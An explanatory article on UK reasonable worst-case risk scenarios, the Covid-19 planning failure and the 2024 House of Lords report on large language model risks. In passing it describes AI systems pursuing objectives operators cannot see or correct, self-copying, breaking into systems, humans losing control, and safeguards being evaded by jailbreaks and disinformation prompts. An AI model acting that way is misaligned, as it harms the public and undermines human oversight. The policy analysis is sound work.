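# Worst-case scenarios for large language models in official national risk reports

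## How governments write a reasonable worst-case scenario

A reasonable worst-case scenario is a written account of how badly one kind of emergency could plausibly go. Governments write them for floods, pandemics, power failures and terrorist attacks, so that the people who run hospitals, councils and ministries can check beforehand whether their plans would work. The scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. Since 2008 the UK has published the results in the National Risk Register, a list of the most serious risks to the country.

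Since 2023, governments and parliaments have also tried to write reasonable worst-case scenarios for large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce language and code, and that can now often use tools and act on a computer. Some of these attempts draw directly on the UK method, including a 2024 House of Lords report that borrowed its impact scale. Officials designed that method for emergencies such as floods and influenza. It performed so poorly with Covid-19 that a parliamentary committee and a public inquiry both called for it to change.

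### Who writes the scenario and who uses it

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) defines a reasonable worst case as "the worst plausible manifestation of that particular risk", excluding highly unlikely variations. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, describes the scenario as a subjective choice somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one.

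Officials have sometimes set a minimum probability for the risks they include. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024), the 2019 assessment excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring within one to two years. In 2014 and 2016, the threshold was 1 in 20,000 over five years.

The results appear in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified and circulates within government and among local emergency planners, and in the National Risk Register, its public version. Each risk belongs to one government department, which writes the scenario and leads the preparations for it.

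The peers describe the process as the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates it, explained it to them. A department first looks for dangers in its own field. It then consults experts, its own chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry, and drafts a scenario. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, brings in independent groups of experts to challenge the draft, and the department turns the resulting version into a scored assessment. Finally, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers review all the assessments and sign them off.

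Challenge panels, with members from industry, charities, universities and local bodies, look for gaps in the evidence, mark what is uncertain and resolve inconsistent scores. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the panels as a guard against groupthink.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the department that writes a scenario also has to prepare for it. In 2021 the Secretariat had no power to formally audit departments' plans, and a department may well hesitate to write down an emergency it cannot afford to meet. Sam Hilton similarly complained in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, to the Lords committee, that officials had based the worst case for influenza on what was challenging yet reasonable to plan for, rather than on the scale of the possible impacts alone.

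Local planners who use these scenarios need to know how many people could fall ill at once, or how many households could lose their water and for how long. England's 38 Local Resilience Forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies, adapt the national scenarios to their own areas. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for example, uses the same five likelihood bands as the national register.

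Central government uses the scenarios more loosely, to identify consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and to build general capabilities to deal with them whatever the cause. This is why officials want a set of scenarios representative enough to plan against, rather than a list of every possible risk.

Canada uses a similar process but scores hazards differently. Under Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants discuss a hazard and then vote on how severe it would be within the next five years, while hazard experts set its likelihood from historical data.

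### The two scales

Every UK scenario receives one score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact. The likelihood score represents the chance that the scenario happens at least once, at the severity described, within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and cyberattacks, because those threats can change much faster.

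The two kinds of risk also require different evidence. For a flood or an industrial accident, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, analysts assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into one percentage.

Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into a single figure. The table shows both scales. The likelihood bands come from the 2026 edition. The impact figures come from the 2025 edition, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives figures for new 2026 entries that fit the same bands.

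| Score | Likelihood within the period | Name of impact band | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

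(The small overlaps in the casualty column are in the original. Casualties include illness, injury and harm to mental health.)

The scores are independent, so a risk can have a 5 for impact and a 1 for likelihood. Both scales are roughly logarithmic. Each step up in likelihood means a risk is about five times more likely, and each step up in cost means ten times the damage. Officials then plot the two scores on a grid called the risk matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. They also give each score a confidence rating, which appears in the individual entries as lines extending from the plotted dot.

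The labels can mislead newcomers. A 5–25% chance is "high" in the 2026 guide but "highly unlikely" on the yardstick that UK intelligence analysts use to express probability. Both labels are reasonable, because the register is a collection of improbable events and a one-in-ten chance is high compared with most of them.

Likelihoods assessed over different time periods also aren't directly comparable. Suppose a cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening over two years and an industrial accident has a 10% chance over five. Both go in the same column, but if each risk is constant over time, the attack has a yearly chance of about 5.1% and the accident about 2.1%. The attack is therefore roughly two and a half times as likely in any given year.

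A more serious defect is that the top level of the impact scale has no upper limit, so an event that kills 1,100 people and one that kills 800,000 can both score 5. As Hilton told the Lords committee, capped five-point scales downplay high-impact risks. The cap on scores does little harm for most entries, since few floods or rail accidents come near it, but it matters a great deal for a risk whose worst form might be hundreds of times the threshold.

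### A pandemic, from scenario to square

For example, the first risk in the UK government's 2026 guide is a pandemic of "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for an illness that a currently unknown pathogen might cause. In this scenario, officials assume that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms and that demand for health and social care is much higher for several years.

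In 2019, officials applied the same 50% assumption to pandemic influenza and estimated that 32.8 million people would fall ill and 820,000 would die. The scenario scores 5 for impact because these figures are at least several hundred times the thresholds for the catastrophic band, which starts above 2,000 casualties or 1,000 deaths.

A briefing for the incoming health secretary in 2018 put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any given year, because three had occurred in the twentieth century. The chance of no pandemic in five years is then 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one is about 14%. That falls in the 5–25% band and gives a likelihood score of 4, the same as the government's current score. The pandemic therefore belongs in the top row of the matrix, one column from the right, where the only other risk in 2026 is a failure of the water supply.

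The 3% in the briefing was the chance of any pandemic, including mild ones, but the figure beside it, 750,000 deaths, was for a severe one. Under the method's own rules, the likelihood score should refer only to the severe scenario, which must be rarer than pandemics in general. A reader who puts the two numbers together will overestimate the chance of a pandemic that severe. This mistake is easy to make with any risk that varies in severity.

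Governments follow the same steps for a cyberattack, but have less history to draw on. In one of the new scenarios for 2026, an attacker breaks into a water company's control systems and releases destructive software, leaving the company unable to monitor or control its own network. Recovery could take several months. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government gives this a 5–25% chance of happening within two years, the period used for malicious risks. It rates the impact as moderate, with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. That puts the attack in the same likelihood band as the pandemic, with an impact rating two levels lower.

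Two other new cyber scenarios, attacks on data centres and on police systems, have the same scores. This may be partly because the government, for secrecy, groups its most sensitive risks on the matrix and plots the average of each group, which hides the most severe scenarios. In the 2025 edition, all cyberattacks on infrastructure shared one position, at moderate impact. But The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that in the 2023 edition's worst case for one of these risks, an attack on the electricity transmission system could instantly and without warning cut off every consumer who lacked a backup generator.

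### Acute and chronic risks

The matrix includes only acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government treats chronic risks separately. These are long-term problems, such as climate change and microbes' growing resistance to drugs, that gradually weaken the economy, national security or people's way of life.

Chronic risks make acute ones more likely or more severe. A warmer climate brings more of the weather that causes floods and wildfires, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against secondary infections. But it makes little sense to ask for the chance that climate change "happens at least once" in five years. Officials took this as a reason to drop chronic risks from the classified assessment, and the 2020 edition of the public register was the last to include them. Officials now assess these risks, including most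 of their work on AI, through a separate exercise based on futures and systems thinking. Since the 2026 update, the departments responsible for acute risks must also show how chronic risks contribute to them.

An LLM fits neither category well, because the same system can draft a fraudulent email, advise a doctor and write software for a water company. Misuse would fall under the two-year period and malfunction under the five-year one, and several departments could claim to own either risk. Slower effects on jobs or public trust would not belong on the matrix.

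### The scenario that missed Covid-19

Before 2020, British officials thought well of their method. In a debate in the House of Lords (2023), a peer recalled that Roger Hargreaves, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, had told the committee that governments around the world regarded the method as a gold standard. The peer also recalled that officials had expected that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths in the UK. By the time of the debate, there had been about 211,000.

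The failure arose because the classified assessments made before the pandemic contained two scenarios for human infectious disease, and a new coronavirus that spread like influenza matched neither. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry set out the figures for both. The 2014 and 2016 assessments put deaths from pandemic influenza at 750,000, and the 2019 assessment put them at 820,000. For an emerging disease of another kind, the 2014 and 2019 assessments assumed 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties. The health department had modelled this second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which never spread widely enough to become a pandemic.

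The planners had imagined a large enough catastrophe, since their influenza scenario assumed far more deaths than Covid-19 had caused by 2023. But they treated influenza as a stand-in for all pandemics. Officials based their preparations on this scenario and gave too little thought to the skills and technology that a different pathogen would require.

The assumptions about the response made things worse. The influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, on the grounds that these were hard to predict, so officials treated mass illness as inevitable. The scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would bring an outbreak under control. As a result, officials never had to work out what tracing and isolation on a national scale would require.

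The risk assessments also did not cover the economic damage from lockdown. A government board later noted that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach before the Inquiry. She argued that no government can plan for everything and that the system aimed to build capabilities it could adapt quickly to events. Several pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than the Secretariat had.

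This argument has some force in general, since each extra scenario needs data, experts and review. It is a weaker defence of this omission, because one more scenario would have closed the gap, and the recent outbreaks of SARS and of MERS, a related disease, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Relying on adaptable capabilities also works only if there is something to adapt. Between 2008 and 2019 the assessments repeatedly included an assurance that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it, received no UK-wide plan, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed. It called the missing scenario "a fundamental error" of the department and the Secretariat.

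Three years earlier, the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee had criticised the process more broadly. It found a bias against unlikely but very damaging risks, and warned that scoring likelihood and impact could create false confidence about which risks deserve priority. It also thought the process failed to capture emergencies that set off others. The committee wanted the government to rely less on forecasting separate disasters and more on general resilience. It proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a chief risk officer, to audit preparations.

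The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method for the Cabinet Office in the same year and concentrated on the scenarios. Its report, *Building resilience*, recommends writing a range of scenarios for each risk to explore uncertainty. It also advises the government to stop letting likelihood determine its priorities, because likelihood is often hard to estimate with confidence.

The Inquiry agreed with both points. In its third recommendation, it asks the UK government and the devolved administrations to move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios altogether. It wants them instead to consider a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, explain how each emergency might be prevented, and analyse how different risks combine.

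### What the government changed

Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the peers' report in the UK government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022). The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) made the first large changes to the public document, drawing on both the Lords inquiry and the engineers' review.

For the first time, officials based the public edition directly on the classified assessment, and they withheld information only for specific reasons such as national security. They also lengthened the period for non-malicious risks from two years to five and replaced the influenza scenario with a more generic pandemic. Robert Hall, who wrote a book on resilience, found the timing odd because a risk profile usually comes before a strategy and shapes it, but this one appeared eight months after the government's resilience framework and five months after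 its review of security and foreign policy.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, published on 16 January 2025, lists 89 risks, the same number as the previous edition. Officials now reassess individual risks as evidence arrives, instead of revising the whole set about every two years. The first changes were modest. For instance, the likelihood score for a conventional attack on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3, while the score for disruption to the world's oil trade routes rose from 2 to 3.

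By then ministers had also responded to the Covid-19 Inquiry and promised to write "multiple and varied scenarios" when assessing impacts. In July 2025 they published their previously secret analysis of chronic risks alongside the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2025).

The UK government published the 2026 edition on 14 July (*National Risk Register 2026*, 2026), and it changed more of the content. It has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) lists several additions, including cyberattacks on data, water and police systems, interference in the democratic process, and a "digital resilience failure". The last of these draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a fault in widely used security software disrupted computers around the world.

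In the 2025 matrix, failure of the water supply had the lowest impact score, minor. Eighteen months later officials rated it catastrophic, explaining that further analysis had revealed much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. Since the score for such a familiar risk moved across the entire scale, a first score for a new technology should have a wide margin of error.

The reform only partly addresses the central criticism. Each entry still rests on a headline worst case, though officials add further scenarios where the impacts would differ substantially or the planning would have to change. For the pandemic, the 2026 guide gives one figure, 50% of the population ill, with a note that the true share could be higher or lower. This is better than using an influenza scenario for every disease, but it falls short of the range the Inquiry asked for.

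The division of labour has also largely survived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* page calls for the government to abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and to put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. But in the House of Commons' *National Resilience Planning* (2026) session in June 2026, the security minister, Dame Angela Eagle, still described the risk assessment as a way to hold lead departments accountable "across all risks".

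A better scenario would not have been enough in any case, because ministers did not act in time even when they had the right one. By early 2020 all four UK governments knew that, in the reasonable worst case, the new virus could infect up to 80% of the population. Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, called February 2020 a "lost month" in its second report, which Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* article summarises.

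## The House of Lords report of 2024: what it treated as the worst case

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee applied the register's impact scale to LLMs. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, includes four scenarios that the committee called reasonable worst cases and rated between "minor" and "moderate" in impact. The committee also discussed a biological attack, a failure of the electricity or water supply, and the loss of human control over AI, but it treated these as separate categories, thought them improbable in the near future, and did not call any of them a reasonable worst case.

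### The committee and its evidence

Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired the 13-member committee, and Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, advised it. The committee usually deals with the media, digital policy and the creative industries, and is separate from the Lords committee that criticised national risk planning in 2021.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. On its inquiry page, also titled *Large language models*, the committee asked what needed to happen over the next one to three years. The final report uses a three-year period throughout, so its near-term judgements run to early 2027. The members heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, met small businesses and visited Google and UCL Business.

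While the committee was working, the government hosted an international summit on AI safety. The members praised the summit but thought that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and to the harms that LLMs could cause soon. Each judgement that a disaster was remote therefore also supported their main policy argument. That is a reason to look closely at how the committee reached these judgements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

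### A borrowed scale

The committee found "little consistency in terms or methods across the literature" on AI risk, so it used the impact bands from the 2023 National Risk Register, which it considered a recognised framework and a useful basis for comparison. These bands match those in the 2025 edition, apart from one small difference in the casualty figures. "Minor" covers up to eight deaths or a cost in the millions of pounds, "limited" up to 40 deaths or tens of millions, and "moderate" up to 200 deaths or hundreds of millions.

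The members described their use of the scale as approximate and did not attempt the full assessment that officials carry out. They kept only the numerical columns, leaving out the scores for effects on essential services, security, public behaviour and international relations. They also did not use the register's likelihood scale. In a footnote they acknowledged that the register uses different periods for malicious and other risks, but they applied three years to both.

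They also left existential risk, meaning a risk to the survival of humanity or to its lasting control over its future, outside the table.

The committee described five ways an LLM could cause harm. Someone might use it for a job it is unfit for, such as diagnosing patients without proper safeguards. Criminals or hostile states might use it as a tool. It might malfunction, or people might gradually come to rely on it too much. Finally, it might pursue objectives of its own that its operators cannot see or correct. The committee's four near-term worst cases are mainly about deliberate misuse, and none covers an accident such as a faulty medical system.

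### The four near-term scenarios

The Communications and Digital Committee expected LLMs to be a "force multiplier" at first, making existing crimes easier and cheaper without creating new kinds of danger. It described the indicative impacts over three years as "ranging from minor to moderate, rather than catastrophic". This rating covers the whole list of risks. The committee did not say which were minor and which were moderate, but some of its figures allow a rough classification.

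The main witness on cyberattacks was Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records his answers from 19 September 2023. He said NCC Group had seen "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the incidents it dealt with. Its wider research had found anecdotal cases of fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices, and its own work suggested that LLMs made attackers slightly more efficient and capable. Anley described the added risk as "small to moderate" but still thought it worth watching, because ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, had already made cyber risks far worse.

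In the committee's worst case, attackers use LLMs to infect more systems in critical public services or national infrastructure. For comparison, it cited WannaCry, a 2017 attack that affected 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, which is "limited" on the scale. If the cost had risen in proportion to the number of trusts, an attack on all of them would have cost about £307 million, which is "moderate". The committee's upper rating is therefore reasonable for a much worse version of WannaCry, and it matches the averaged position of infrastructure cyberattacks in the 2025 register.

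On terrorism, the committee cited Europol, the EU's police agency, which had found LLMs useful for producing propaganda. It also described the leak of Meta's LLaMA model onto 4chan, an online forum, where users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded attempts to take them down. In the worst case, propaganda or instructions from LLMs lead to more attacks.

Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021. That many deaths in a single event would be "moderate", but spread over 18 years they average about five a year, which is "minor". The yearly figure fits the scenario better because the committee described a rise in attacks rather than one large attack. If LLMs doubled the average rate, the extra deaths in a typical year would still be in the lowest band. But terrorist deaths vary widely from year to year, and an average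 is a poor guide to how many people one attack could kill.

The third scenario concerns synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against such material, told reporters that realistic AI images were appearing "right now", and warned that offenders could make them offline with legal software. AI images were still a small share of all such material, which reportedly appeared on 255,000 webpages in the previous year. In the worst case, so much of this material would circulate that the police could not respond, and they would find it harder to identify and help real victims. The register counts harm to mental health as a casualty, so this scenario could be placed on the scale, but the committee did not estimate the number of victims. Most of the evidence was about image generators, a different technology from the language models in the report's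 title.

In the fourth scenario, interference by states or other groups undermines confidence in an election, leading to long-term disagreement about whether the result was valid. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected that people would "almost certainly" use LLMs to fabricate content before the next national vote, due by January 2025. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put disinformation first on his list of immediate risks.

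The committee took its figures from Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation company Logically. He said that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, had spent $10–20 million on its campaign around the 2016 US election, and that experts thought someone could now repeat it for about $1,000. His other evidence doesn't support such a large fall. By his account, 60–80% of the money had gone on creating and testing messages, which LLMs could automate. Even if the campaign had cost $10 million and LLMs removed 80% of that, about $2 million would remain. The committee claimed only that comparable *materials* would cost $1,000. It also reported his finding that safeguards had stopped only 15% of the prompts his company used to request disinformation.

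The committee could not rate a disputed election in its table, although several of its witnesses worried most about that risk. Such an election might kill nobody and cause no direct financial damage, and the committee had taken only the columns with numbers from the register. Officials using the full register could have scored the election's effects on security and public behaviour.

### Why the scenarios have no likelihood

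The committee did not give any of the four scenarios a likelihood band. The only reason it gave was its general statement that it would not replicate the official process, which it would have struggled to do anyway.

Government analysts can draw on the intelligence agencies when they estimate the chance of an attack, whereas the committee questioned its witnesses in public. The committee asked whether the government was expanding its defences against these four risks, and the government listed its programmes but declined to give details.

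The scenarios are also too loosely defined to have a probability. Nobody can estimate the chance of "higher" infection rates without knowing how much higher. The register usually gives the chance that something will happen at least once, but other harms, such as the circulation of AI-generated abuse images, had already happened.

The four scenarios may also not be worst cases in the register's sense. They look more like the harms that the committee's members expected soon. The committee thought much more destructive cyberattacks and the release of a biological agent by terrorists were plausible enough to describe, but it put them under the separate heading of catastrophic risk, whereas officials keep rare and severe emergencies on the main matrix.

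### Three routes to a catastrophe

The Communications and Digital Committee defined a catastrophe as an event in the top band of the scale, with more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties, "and/or" more than £10 billion of damage. It described three ways one might happen.

In the first scenario, an LLM makes it easier for a terrorist group or a hostile state to create and release a biological or chemical agent. The committee cited research in which models had already provided some relevant information, but noted that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and, probably, sophisticated facilities.

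The second is a destructive cyber tool. A future model might move around the internet with little supervision, break into systems, use payment services and improve itself, so that its effects compounded. The committee found that such tools did not yet exist, though researchers were already making progress on the components. The government assessed that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025.

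The third route is the accidental failure of a model that operators have connected to the water, gas or electricity network, or to a military planning system, either directly or through a supplier's software. A sudden failure could cause an outage that engineers would find very hard to fix, because they cannot trace how an LLM arrives at its outputs. The members also judged it too early to consider using LLMs in critical infrastructure.

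John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that diagnosing faults in LLMs was a huge research problem (*Corrected oral evidence*, 8 November 2023). He compared them with Britain's air traffic control system, which failed in 2014. Its designers found the fault in 45 minutes because they had built the software so that they could analyse it. If they had just switched it back on, it would have failed again in the same way. McDermid said that nobody could yet diagnose an LLM like this.

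### "Not likely" within three years

The committee's judgement on these three routes was firmer in its conclusion than in its discussion. In the discussion, it reported that most of the evidence suggested catastrophes were "less likely within the next three years", which is only a comparison. In the conclusion, it judged the probability itself, calling catastrophes "not likely within three years, though this cannot be ruled out".

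The event described in the conclusion also differs from the one in the definition. Either deaths or financial damage would be enough to meet the definition, but the conclusion refers to "thousands of UK fatalities and tens of billions in financial damages". Read literally, the conclusion does not cover a cyberattack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody, which would be a catastrophe under the definition.

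The committee cited five written submissions to support its view of what most of the evidence suggested. They came from the Royal Academy of Engineering, Microsoft, Google with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the government's science and technology department. Three were from companies that develop LLMs. Developers know more than anyone about their next models, so their views deserve weight, but the committee had warned that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or playing down risk.

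The report also cited two questions about existential risk from the September hearing. Neither witness, in answering them, estimated the chance of an event that killed 1,000 people within three years.

The strongest evidence about catastrophes was that nobody could measure how close they were. Professor Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, explained why in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 28 November. She could describe each step by which a case of swine flu might become a pandemic, which is why health officials know what to watch for. For AI, she said, there was no "engineer's description between here and the catastrophic risk". Without one, nobody could define warning indicators, meaning measurable signs that a risk is coming closer.

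The committee called the lack of known warning signs for a catastrophe an "intelligence blind spot", but said there was "no cause for panic". The two findings are hard to reconcile. If nobody knows which signs would come before a catastrophe, seeing none is weak evidence that a catastrophe isn't near. The committee could still point to capabilities that models lack and to the obstacles facing an attacker, which support a cautious "not likely" but not a numerical probability.

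### How the witnesses would make a model safe

Russell thought developers were working backwards by training a powerful system first and then trying to stop it from misbehaving. Researchers, including his own group, had found simple ways around these safeguards. He preferred the approach of nuclear regulators, who require a company to show, before it builds a plant, that the design will almost never fail. He doubted that any LLM developer could guarantee that its system would not copy itself. He thought a system that did so, or that broke into another computer, should be recalled immediately.

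McDermid also called testing before release "necessary but far from sufficient", because an LLM can behave in too many different ways for anyone to try them all. Most of the unsafe systems he had seen were flawed from the first concept. He recommended a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators could be more flexible where a mistake is easy to detect and correct, but should require stricter approval where people could die.

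McLean was less troubled by systems that nobody fully understands. Scientists do not know why some medicines work, but regulators have other ways of making sure they are safe enough. A new drug goes through laboratory tests, then usually tests on animals, and then trials on a few people. But she said AI did not yet have an equivalent of even these early stages. She acknowledged that others had argued vigorously against using medicine as a model.

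The fourth expert, Phil Blunsom, was a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells LLMs. He thought researchers already had a good sense of what caused problems such as hallucination, in which a model invents plausible falsehoods. He wanted regulators to have enough expertise to ask the right questions, and the public to better understand what the systems cannot do. He also said any use in medicine or law that affects people's lives should be "heavily regulated".

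These differences affect how much a planner should rely on a successful test. In McLean's view, a good set of trials might eventually be enough even if nobody understood how the model worked. For McDermid and Russell, a model could pass many tests and still fail in a way nobody had thought to test for. The committee drew on both positions, recommending mandatory tests and asking for ways to encourage developers to make systems safe from the start.

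### The spread of open models

Any safeguard is harder to maintain when developers publish a model's trained parameters, because anyone can then run and alter the model. Such models are now usually called open-weight, but the committee used the broader term "open access", which covers different degrees of openness.

The members heard that a small team could train some open models in six hours, for a few hundred dollars of rented computing. Google DeepMind told them that users could get around any safeguards on a published model and that the spread of its capabilities was "irreversible". No central registry showed where a model had come from, and many models would be hosted overseas, where British regulators could not easily reach them.

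Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, argued the opposite at the November hearing. He said that when more people can examine a model, they can find and fix more of its faults, and that a few engineers in one part of the world should not decide what counts as safe. McDermid was not fully persuaded, because he thought publishing billions of parameters does not help much if nobody can make sense of them.

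The committee accepted part of each argument. It found "a credible security risk from the rapid and uncontrollable proliferation" of highly capable open models, but thought a complete ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It also noted that thieves, spies or disgruntled employees might leak closed models. It expected that open models would probably not outperform the best closed ones within three years. That is only partly reassuring, because an open model can become dangerous by passing a fixed level of capability, even if closed models are still ahead.

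### Existential risk

In the committee's baseline scenario for existential risk, governments and companies gradually build extremely intelligent AI into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage, and humans later lose control. People might hand over more and more decisions to systems they no longer understand, or an AI might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. For scale, the committee cited estimates of 2–5 billion deaths from an uncontrolled nuclear war and more than 7 billion from a biological extinction event.

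Blunsom and Russell discussed this risk at the September hearing, and they agreed more than the committee's short quotations suggest. In his full sentence, Blunsom said that he did not see a "strong existential risk" from LLMs that would need a national response on the level of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Russell said he "would not completely disagree" about the models that existed then.

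They differed on where the technology was going. Russell did not think that LLMs led directly to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, but he considered them "a piece of the puzzle". The largest missing piece was the ability to plan over a long period in the real world. A person who decides to attend a meeting makes that general decision first and fills in the details, such as each footstep, later. Researchers did not know how to make AI do this, but many groups were working on the problem and making rapid progress.

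Russell also said that AI systems, which talk to hundreds of millions of people, might slowly make Western countries and China more hostile to each other until they went to war without knowing why. This would not require a single, superintelligent machine. Lord Griffiths, a member of the committee, said, "It frightened the life out of me."

Russell "could not say with any certainty that it will take more than 20 years" to solve the remaining problems. The committee quoted this remark, but not his earlier one that some of his distinguished colleagues thought there might be "as little as five years" to work out what to do. Russell himself was a little more conservative, but that range covers the whole decade that the committee went on to judge.

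### From disputed testimony to "almost certain"

The committee expressed its conclusions in words, without percentages:

| Outcome | The committee's words | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The four near-term security risks | No likelihood; impacts "minor to moderate" | Three years |
| Unexpected, "game-changing" leaps in what AI can do | "A realistic possibility" | Three years |
| A catastrophe | "Not likely", but "cannot be ruled out" | Three years |
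| An existential risk comes about | "Almost certain" that it will not | Three years |
| An existential risk comes about | "Highly likely" that it will not | A decade |
| An existential risk comes about | "Non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" | None given |
| Widespread unemployment across sectors | "Not plausible" | "Imminent" |

The three-year judgement on existential risk is better supported. No existing system could pose such a threat, and existing systems lacked abilities they would need to do so. The baseline scenario is also slow, since people would first have to build these systems into armies, governments and markets. But the committee thought sudden leaps in capability were possible and would be hard to forecast. "Almost certain" is therefore sound only if there would still be a long delay between a leap and disaster. The committee seems to have assumed this but never argued for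 it.

The ten-year judgement has much less evidence to support it. The only relevant number in the committee's discussion comes from surveys in which industry respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. If a disaster requires AI at least that capable, the chance of avoiding one until then is at least 90%, which would justify "highly likely". The committee did not make this argument, which depends on a survey result that some experts considered too high and others too low.

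McLean explained in the late November hearing that expert opinion could not settle the matter because there was "not that much evidence", which left room for many views. She said the split was not between companies and universities. Evidence expected in the following year on what the next very large models could do might resolve some of the disagreement. At the same hearing Lord Lipsey, another member, remarked on the "sheer degree of disparity" he had heard over months of evidence. Phrases as firm as "almost certain" convey little of that disparity.

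The phrases may also imply more risk than the members intended. The committee did not define them, but most appear on the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. On that yardstick, "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%, and a "remote chance" is at most 5%. By those definitions, the committee's wording implies a 10–20% chance of an existential disaster within a decade. If the risk were constant, the chance over five years would be about 5–11%, which would have the same likelihood score as a pandemic in the register.

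The members clearly did not mean this, since their summary called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and the overall likelihood "remote". They were probably using the words loosely. But a planner needs to know whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand, and these phrases could mean either.

### Bias, personal data and jobs

The committee discussed several social harms but did not describe a worst case for any of them. LLMs learn from data that reflects existing prejudice and inequality, so they might discriminate when companies use them to choose job applicants or assess borrowers. A model that repeatedly misdiagnosed patients from minority groups could cause casualties, which the impact scale could measure, but the committee gave no estimate of them.

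Irene Solaiman, of the AI platform Hugging Face, thought that measurement was often impossible. She said that complex social issues were very hard to quantify in a technical system, and that some effects, including those on employment, would appear only after people had used the models for some time. Adriano Koshiyama, whose company Holistic AI audits such systems, said that researchers had repeatedly shown free facial recognition software to be biased by race, gender and age, yet nobody had fixed it and businesses still used it.

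On data protection, the members worried that models might reveal personal information from their training data, and that developers could not easily remove it from a trained model. They were particularly concerned about companies that work with NHS records, because an overseas corporation with interests in insurance or credit scoring might buy such a company.

The committee based its view of jobs partly on studies of earlier technologies, in which new work had broadly replaced what was lost. It expected disruption in administration, law and IT, and possibly severe pressure on print journalism. It also warned that automating routine tasks could remove entry-level professional jobs. Its finding that "imminent and widespread cross-sector unemployment is not plausible" does not rule out large losses in particular occupations, or wider losses later.

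### What the committee recommended

Many of the recommendations on risk went to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, which was then called the AI Safety Institute. The government replied to the report in May 2024. The main requests were:

| Who should act | What the committee asked for |
|---|---|
| Government, with industry | Expand existing defences against cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, and report on progress, especially before elections |
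| Government | Publish a classification of AI risks and a risk register, ideally aligned with the National Security Risk Assessment and covering social harms |
| AI Security Institute | Publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and their warning indicators; then plan defences and encourage safer design |
| AI Security Institute | Find ways to identify and track models after release, standardise their documentation, and review when it is safe to publish code, parameters and training data |
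| AI Security Institute | Develop reliable ways to identify and reduce social harms |
| Government | Introduce mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models |
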